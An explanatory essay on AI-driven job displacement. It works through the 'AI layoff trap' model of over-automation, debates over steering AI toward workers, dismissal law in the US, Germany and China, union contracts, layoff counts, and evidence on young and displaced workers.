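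How governments tax capital also affects whether they can afford to compensate people. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid growth from AI could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its 2026 share of income, because capital income is taxed less than labour income. If AI shifts income towards capital, leaving redistribution to the tax system, as Kaplow and Shavell favour, would therefore probably require changes to that system.

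### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms might automate too much for a different reason, which is that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff keeps the whole saving, but the people it dismisses then spend less at every firm in the industry, so its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose an industry has seven identical firms. Each worker costs $50,000 a year and AI can do the same job for $15,000, so a replacement saves $35,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost pay through new work or benefits. Each dismissal then reduces the industry's sales by:

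share spent on the industry × share of pay not recovered × wage = 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500

The firm that dismisses the worker bears a seventh of this, or $2,500, and so gains $32,500. The seven firms together gain only $17,500.

If the cost of fitting AI into a job rises evenly from nothing for the easiest job to automate to $50,000 a year for the hardest, each firm automates the 65% of jobs for which this cost is below $32,500. If the firms decided together, they would automate only 35%, and automation would raise yearly profits by about $3,100 per original job instead of about $800. Knowing this does not help a firm acting alone, because if it holds back, it gives up its own savings and still loses sales because of its rivals' dismissals.

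| Firms in the industry | Jobs each firm automates | Best level for all the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 53% | 35% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 70% | 35% |

Competition therefore makes the problem worse, whereas a monopolist has no reason to automate too much because it bears all the lost sales. The case for antitrust action in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* is consistent with this because it concerns competition among the companies that develop AI, not those that use it.

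Re-employment matters even more. If dismissed workers quickly found jobs that paid as well, the industry would lose no sales, and automating 70% of jobs would be best for each firm and for all of them together. If the new jobs paid 20% more, firms would automate too little, replacing 71% of jobs when 80% would be best. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses.

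They compare six policies. The table applies each of them to the industry with seven firms.

| Policy | Effect in the example | Solves the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, so that workers recover 60% of lost pay | The gap between the actual and best levels falls from 30 points to 17 | Partly |
| Giving workers all the profits | Automation falls from 65% to 61% | Partly |
| Universal basic income | No change in automation | No |
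| Tax on profits | No change in automation | No |
| Agreement among five of the firms | Members automate 45%, but each would gain by breaking the agreement | No |
| Automation tax of $15,000 a job | Automation falls to 35% | Yes |

A basic income goes to everyone, whether or not they have lost a job, so it doesn't change what a firm gains by dismissing a worker. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. The automation tax works because it charges the firm for the $15,000 of lost sales that would otherwise fall on its six rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a country adopting the tax alone might push automation abroad.

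The example exaggerates the problem for any single industry, because few people spend half their income on what their own industry makes. If workers spent 1% of their income that way, each dismissal would cost the industry only $350. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the harm, because dismissed workers also spend less everywhere else. That is true, but the model should then also count what owners spend everywhere else. If the owners spent half of each $35,000 saving, they would replace all of the lost sales.

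The model also measures the loss in money. In its basic version, firms produce as much as before, so lower spending reduces prices. Customers save what firms lose on each sale. The firms' loss is a pecuniary externality, like the losses that Heath thinks competitors may impose on one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure understates the benefits when AI increases output and prices fall. The harm would be greater if prices stayed high and firms cut production, as in a recession, but governments and central banks have other ways to respond to a general fall in spending.

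They say the clearest sign of the trap would be mass layoffs alongside falling profits, and that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce both. For now, the model gives weak support for taxing automation. It is more useful as an argument against the idea that what is rational for each firm must be good for firms as a group.

### Whether governments could choose better

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the concept of pro-worker AI is confused. A pro-worker technology is supposed to spread capabilities to more workers and make expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. When schools taught everyone to read, the few who could already read lost their advantage. Education is therefore an expertise-levelling technology, and by this definition it isn't unambiguously pro-worker.

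Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson themselves say that a technology with mixed effects may still be desirable. But Gans's objection shows that their definition is a poor guide to policy, because a government that wanted to help workers as a whole would often choose to spread scarce skills, even if the experts who already had them lost income.

Economists supported action on fossil fuels because polluters did not pay for the damage they caused, and Gans sees no comparable reason to favour particular kinds of AI. Cochrane similarly demands a documented market failure. The clerks and the $1.5m software are an example of one, because the firm ignores a loss to the clerks that is larger than its own gain. But the natural remedy is to make the firm take account of that loss, which does not require anyone to decide which kinds of AI are good for workers.

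Officials may also lack the knowledge to make that decision. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies Hayek's argument that people close to a market know things that planners don't. For example, cash machines seemed likely to replace bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

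Some examples in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* support this objection. One is an AI assistant that helps cleaners plan and check their work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson contrast it with an app that Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers, which they do not consider pro-worker. They suspect that the technology is much the same and only the intentions differ, and they can't predict whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too. A government department choosing between such products would face the same difficulty.

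The objection is weaker against general rules that leave the choice of technology to firms. Acemoglu told Brookings that the beauty of removing tax distortions is that "you are leaving automation decisions in the private sector". But officials also need knowledge to set a tax on automation. Suppose they impose the $15,000 tax in the industry with seven firms because they think dismissed workers recover 30% of their pay, when in fact the workers recover all of it. Firms would then automate 40% of jobs when 70% would be best, an error as large as the one the tax was meant to correct.

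Robert Atkinson, who in February defended layoffs at profitable companies, rejects the aim of steering altogether. In ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, from August 2026, he argues that living standards rise largely because people do old tasks with less labour, as farmers did with tractors. He cites official figures showing that about 66% of workers displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years had found new ones, and that most of those now working full time earned at least as much as before. He wants the government to help people change jobs rather than suppress technologies that raise productivity.

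Atkinson is right that many people would be glad for machines to take over dull or painful work, which a definition based on expertise tends to leave out. But he exaggerates when he says the three economists treat displacement as a permanent disaster, because they explicitly accept that automation brings benefits. Even in his figures, about a third of displaced workers have no new job. More importantly, saving labour isn't the same as saving resources, as the $1.5m software shows.

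The campaign to steer AI has nonetheless gained support among economists. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised *We Must Act Now*, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. It calls for more research and for policies and institutions that ensure AI "complements human capabilities and benefits society". Acemoglu, who signed it, spoke of an urgent need to "redirect" AI.

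The number of signatures shows that many experts are worried, but not that they agree on a market failure or a remedy. Korinek's argument about timing is more persuasive. Societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity, he points out, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This supports preparing to help people who lose their jobs more strongly than it supports choosing technologies. Such help would be useful whichever kinds of AI succeed, while choosing technologies helps only if officials can tell in advance which kinds will benefit workers.

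## How different rules handle AI-driven job cuts

Few governments have tried to choose which AI tools firms build, but most regulate dismissal. Replacing the same staff can therefore cost an employer nothing in one place and two years of savings in another. Suppose the 40 clerks work at a site with 100 employees, each clerk has ten years' service, and the software still saves the firm $1.6m a year.

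### Notice and disclosure in the United States

Under at-will employment, American employers do not have to justify a dismissal. In *Payne v. Western & Atlantic Railroad* (1884), the Tennessee Supreme Court held that employers may dismiss people "for good cause, for no cause or even for cause morally wrong". The exceptions mostly concern discrimination, retaliation and broken contracts, and none covers dismissing a clerk because software is cheaper. The court's wording implies that some lawful dismissals are wrong.

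The main federal duty is to give notice. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects at least 50 workers at one site (SHRM, *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*). The firm has only 40 clerks, so it owes them no notice under the federal Act. New York's own law covers smaller firms and applies to layoffs of 25 or more people if they make up a third of the site's workforce. The clerks meet that test, so the firm would have to give them 90 days' notice (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, which for a clerk means about $8,200 in wages.

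The federal law excuses short notice if the employer could not reasonably have foreseen the circumstances that caused the layoff. A firm that has spent months testing the software that replaces its workers would find it hard to claim this exception.

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. A little over a year later, according to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation. It is hard to believe that automation of any kind played no part in any of them. Employers who answer yes have to name the technology and may attract bad publicity, and they may be able to avoid both by truthfully describing the same cuts as a reorganisation. A bill in the New York State Senate would write the disclosure into the state's labour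 law. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a federal bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. Unless such laws define what counts as an AI-related layoff, employers may still not report any.

### Consultation and payment in Germany

In Germany, an employer needs a justification to dismiss someone who has worked for six months at an establishment with more than ten employees. If the justification is economic, the employer must be ready to prove three things in court: the work no longer exists, the worker could not fill another vacancy in the company even after reasonable retraining, and the choice of whom to dismiss took account of age, length of service, dependants and disability. Judges leave the decision to buy the software to the owner unless it is plainly arbitrary.

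Employees can also elect a works council. In a company with more than 20 employees, managers have to inform and consult the council before they make large job cuts or introduce fundamentally new working methods. The council can delay the cuts by insisting on proper talks, but it cannot veto them. It has more power over compensation, because if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can impose a "social plan" after weighing the workers' losses against what the company can afford. Companies often start from half a month's pay for each year of service, which would give each clerk about $20,800, or roughly one year of the pay she will lose.

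This is close to Hicks's proposal that economists consider every reform together with a compensation scheme. The owner decides whether to replace the clerks, but someone else can decide what compensation they get.

A dispute at TikTok's Berlin office shows how much room there is to argue over severance pay. In 2025 the company planned to close a team of about 150 video moderators and move their work to AI and outside contractors. The union ver.di organised strikes and demanded severance of three years' pay, six times what someone with twelve years' service would get under the formula of half a month's pay per year. German law gave the staff little chance of stopping the cuts, so they were mostly trying to make them more expensive.

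Since 2021, German employers have had to tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI, and the council can call in an expert at the company's expense. But in 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because employees used private accounts that the employer could not monitor.

European Union law sets minimum rules on collective dismissals for all member states. At a site with 100 employees, an employer who plans ten or more dismissals within 30 days generally has to consult the workers' representatives first and try to reach an agreement. In 2005, after the German care worker Irmtraud Junk challenged her dismissal, the European Court of Justice held that employers must consult before giving notice. This also applies when a firm replaces workers with software, whatever its reasons for buying it.

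### What Chinese tribunals have decided

Chinese tribunals have ruled directly on whether replacing a worker with AI is a choice. Under the Labour Contract Law, an employer can dismiss a worker with ordinary severance if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides fail to agree on a new one. Ordinary severance is one month's pay for each year of service, capped for high earners, and an employer who dismisses someone unlawfully owes double that amount.

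In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a case about a man who had collected map data by hand since July 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, abolished his department and dismissed him late that year. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that he won in arbitration and in two courts. A change in "objective circumstances" can justify dismissal only if it is unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control, as when a new law forces a factory to move. The tribunals held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and that it could not shift the risk onto its employee. The company also had too little evidence that it had tried to renegotiate his contract. With about 15 years' service, he would have been due about 30 months' pay if the cap on compensation did not apply.

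The employer argued, in effect, that market conditions required the change. The tribunals accepted that it was responding to competition but still considered the response voluntary. That is reasonable for a company that could have retrained or reassigned one employee. It would be less reasonable for a firm close to failure, but Chinese law separately allows layoffs when a business is in serious difficulty.

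The Beijing tribunals' view of foresight is more debatable. Hardly anyone in 2009 could have predicted that AI would be collecting map data by 2024. The tribunals must have meant that a technology company should expect its technology to change, even if it can't say how. They put the risk of new inventions on the employer, whereas the hard-boiled reply that Hicks discussed leaves it with the people who lose out. The employer is usually better placed to bear that risk, since a company can spread it over many jobs and a worker has only one.

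A second case came from Hangzhou, a centre of the Chinese AI industry. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a worker named Zhou, who joined a technology company in November 2022 for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). He checked the output of AI models until the models took over that work. The company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and, when he refused, dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan, more than a year's salary. Zhou sought more, and the court agreed with him that the dismissal was unlawful, because automation was not the kind of major change the law covers and a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quotes, the judges noted that the company had not cited downsizing or operating difficulties.

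Accounts of the award are less clear. 21CTO reports in *Chinese Court Rules AI‑Driven Job Replacement Cannot Justify Dismissal* that it was more than 260,000 yuan. That is less than Zhou had turned down, unless it was added to the original offer.

Neither ruling bans employers from replacing people with AI. Workers and employers can agree to end a contract, and Chinese law lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for a mass layoff. Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, explains that employers can use this ground only if they still need to make cuts after trying to change staff contracts. According to Kaizen CPA, an accounting firm, the layoff must cover at least about 20 people or a tenth of the workforce. The employer has to explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, listen to their opinions and report its plan to the labour authority.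 The firm may therefore find it easier to lawfully replace all 40 clerks than to replace one. Chinese judges and arbitrators pay attention to "typical cases", but courts there are not bound by them as American courts are by precedent.

In October 2026, the General Office of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment. They contain 18 tasks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), and most encourage action rather than require it. The full text, reprinted in 凤凰网's *国务院办公厅发文* (2026), asks officials to promote AI first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers, and to be cautious about its pace in labour-intensive industries. It encourages companies to warn affected workers in advance, help them change jobs and experiment with a "buffer period" before unemployment. However, officials must assess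 the employment risk when they review projects that need market-access approval and could cause large job losses.

Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* quotes Wei Qijia, a government researcher who wants to regulate job displacement that brings no matching benefit to society. The $1.5m software from the earlier example would fit that description, but an official reviewing the purchase would have to know what the clerks could earn elsewhere.

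### Two union contracts

Unions in the United States have negotiated protections that the law doesn't provide. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas reached contracts with MGM Resorts, Caesars and Wynn that require up to six months' notice of new technology. A worker who loses a job to the technology gets $2,000 for each year of service. The clerks would each receive $20,000 under such a contract, almost exactly what they would get under the German formula.

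After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, won a six-year contract that raises pay by about 62% and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Port operators can introduce some semi-automated equipment if they meet staffing conditions.

The casino workers put a price on automation, whereas the dockworkers won a ban on one kind of it until 2030, regardless of how much money it would save. Few workers could negotiate such a ban. Ships have to unload somewhere, so a port strike quickly hurts thousands of businesses. A strike by the clerks would be much less of a threat because their employer already has software that can do their work.

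### Whether the rules only raise costs

*AI, Creative Destruction, and the Politicization of Economic Change*, a 2026 Mises Wire article from the Mises Institute, an American free-market organisation, objects to all such measures. It describes reports that Chinese regulators warned technology companies not to cut jobs as they adopted AI. If AI lets six people do the work of ten, it argues, making the company keep all ten "simply raises costs and reduces efficiency". It repeats Hayek's point about the limits of officials' knowledge, and adds that politicians notice the worker who loses a job more readily than the future jobs innovation would create. It also argues that resources kept in protected jobs are not available for new industries.

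This is a good objection to the dockworkers' ban and to informal pressure on Chinese companies, but most of the rules above let a firm cut jobs if it waits, consults or pays. The table shows how long the firm's savings would take to cover the payments, first for the $0.4m software and then for the $1.5m software, which saves only $0.5m a year. The figures ignore legal fees and the Chinese cap on severance.

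| Rule | Payment per clerk | Total for 40 clerks | Months of savings, $0.4m software | Months of savings, $1.5m software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| New York, with 90 days' notice | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Las Vegas union contract | $20,000 | $0.80m | 6 | 19 |
| Germany, half a month per year | $20,800 | $0.83m | 6 | 20 |
| China, lawful mass layoff | $41,700 | $1.67m | 13 | 40 |
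| China, unlawful dismissal | $83,300 | $3.33m | 25 | 80 |

If the firm expects to use the software for three years, it will buy the cheaper version under every rule in the table. The cost of ordinary Chinese severance would stop it from buying the expensive version, which wastes $0.3m a year, so no official would have to judge the technology.

Severance is a crude tool, however, because it depends on how long people have worked for the firm, not on how much they will lose. If the clerks could immediately find equally well-paid jobs, even the $1.5m software would be worth buying, but Chinese severance would still stop the purchase. Notice can also be expensive. If New York's 90-day notice period delays the switch to the cheaper software, the firm forgoes about $0.4m, although it can usually install and test the software in the meantime. Employers who expect these costs may also hire fewer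 people.

It is hard to tell whether countries with stricter dismissal laws adopt AI more slowly, because countries differ in many other ways. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of European firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Denmark, where dismissal is fairly easy, had the highest share, at 42%. Sweden, which protects jobs more strictly, reached 35%, while Romania had 5%. Wealth and digital skills probably explain more of this range than dismissal law does.

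Research on earlier technology gives the objection some support. Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind found in 2016 that risky, innovative industries were smaller in countries with strict employment protection. Companies whose projects often fail need to be able to let people go. Established factories seem to be different. The International Federation of Robotics counted 429 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in Germany and 470 in China in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States. Strict dismissal rules evidently did not stop German factories from automating, though they may have affected how those factories automated. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that German workers in industries that installed more robots were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role. The factories adjusted largely by hiring fewer young people.

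### How many job cuts firms blame on AI

The best-known count of announced job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs. Its *Challenger Report* for November (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts, 71% more than in October. The total for the first eleven months of 2026 was 692,510, down 41% from the same period of 2025, when the federal government made very large cuts.

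Employers blamed AI for 28% of the November cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, noted that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI as well as technology companies. A Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), gives the underlying numbers:

| Period | Job cuts that employers attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
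|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| Since the count began in 2023 | 214,218 | – |

The 2026 figure is 160% higher than a year earlier, but it counts announced cuts, some of which are spread over several years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. That month, announced cuts jumped to 16,807 in consumer products and to 15,790 in Ohio, where the company is based. Much of November's AI total may therefore be one company's plan for the next four years. October's AI total was less than a sixteenth as large, so monthly figures are weak evidence of a trend. For comparison, American employers lay off or discharge more than a million people in an ordinary month.

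The attributions are doubtful because Challenger records the reasons that employers give. An executive who over-hired in 2022 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the staff unnecessary. The New York notices suggest that employers are less eager to tell the state the same thing. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasted such claims with labour-market data, and relayed advice from Challenger and the data company Lightcast that a layoff plan must name the work AI changes. That would also be a good test for outsiders, because a company that can't name any such work has probably cut the jobs for another reason. The clerks' employer could pass it by showing which documents the software now processes.

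### The young workers whom firms don't hire

Payroll records do not depend on what employers choose to say. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published a year earlier, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that use the payroll company ADP. The study ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could help with or take over, divided them into five groups, and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

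They found no evidence of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and firms adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay.

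How AI was used also seemed to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models to separate occupations where AI mainly performs tasks from those where it mainly assists people. Youth employment fell only in the first group. High interest rates and remote work don't easily explain this pattern, because they would affect both groups similarly.

Education is a more serious rival explanation. In one comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points once the researchers allowed for how many people in each occupation have degrees. Demand for graduates may have been weakening for other reasons, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Some differences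 between exposed and other occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their results as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused. A brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain.

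The shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people. Departures fell, at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. If AI is responsible, most of the rules in this section protect workers who already have jobs rather than the young people affected. A 23-year-old whom no firm has hired gets no notice under the WARN Act, has no works council to negotiate for her and can't claim severance in Beijing. Strict dismissal rules could make things worse for her, as they may have done for young Germans when factories installed robots. Training and strong demand for labour generally would help her more, and the Chinese guidelines do promote AI training for graduates and the unemployed.

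Labour's share of national income has also fallen. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Profits and other income are therefore growing faster than pay, but this doesn't show that AI has made workers poorer. If total income grows by 5% and pay by 4%, a share of 50% falls to 49.5% even though pay has risen. The share was also declining long before anyone used language models.

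### Whether displaced workers recover

People who defend layoffs often point out that earlier technologies destroyed many jobs and that people found new ones, which is right for the workforce as a whole. *AI's Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions that Govern Its Use* (Stout, 2025) cites a review of 127 studies, of which 29% found that technology increased overall employment and 18% found a decrease. American unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026.

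But the people who get the new jobs may not be the ones who lost the old ones. In 1993, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania during the 1980s still earned about 25% less than expected about six years after losing them. The clerks in the example lose 40%, which is more than most displaced workers lose but still realistic.

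Competition from Chinese imports provides a more recent test. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Jae Song compared workers in American industries with high and low exposure to those imports between 1992 and 2007. Workers in the more exposed industries lost almost half a year's pay in total. Well-paid workers mostly moved to other industries without much loss, while low-paid workers moved from one exposed job to another. In 2025 Autor, Dorn, Hanson and others found that employment in the affected places had more than recovered after 2010, mainly because younger people, immigrants and women had entered service jobs there. Few of the former factory workers had shared in the recovery.

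Stout blames institutions for this damage, including weak retraining and Americans' declining willingness or ability to move. That is partly convincing, because better support would surely have reduced the losses. But trade or technology may also be to blame, since without the new imports there would have been much less to recover from.

Office workers who lose jobs to AI may find new ones more easily than factory workers displaced by imports did, because they often live in cities with many employers rather than in small towns that depended on a few factories. But factory workers could move into work that Chinese imports did not threaten, while AI may also threaten the jobs that office workers move into. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that AI agents succeed about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Retraining that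 worked in the past may therefore not work as well for clerks who move into other computer work.

Estimates of lifetime losses also give a rough idea of how much compensation would be enough. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter calculated in 2011 that losing a job in a mass layoff costs American men with at least three years' service an average of 1.4 years of their old pay in future earnings when unemployment is below 6%. For a clerk on $50,000, that is $70,000. The German formula would cover about 30% of it and ordinary Chinese severance about 60%. When unemployment is above 8%, the average loss doubles to 2.8 years of pay, but severance based on length of service stays the same.
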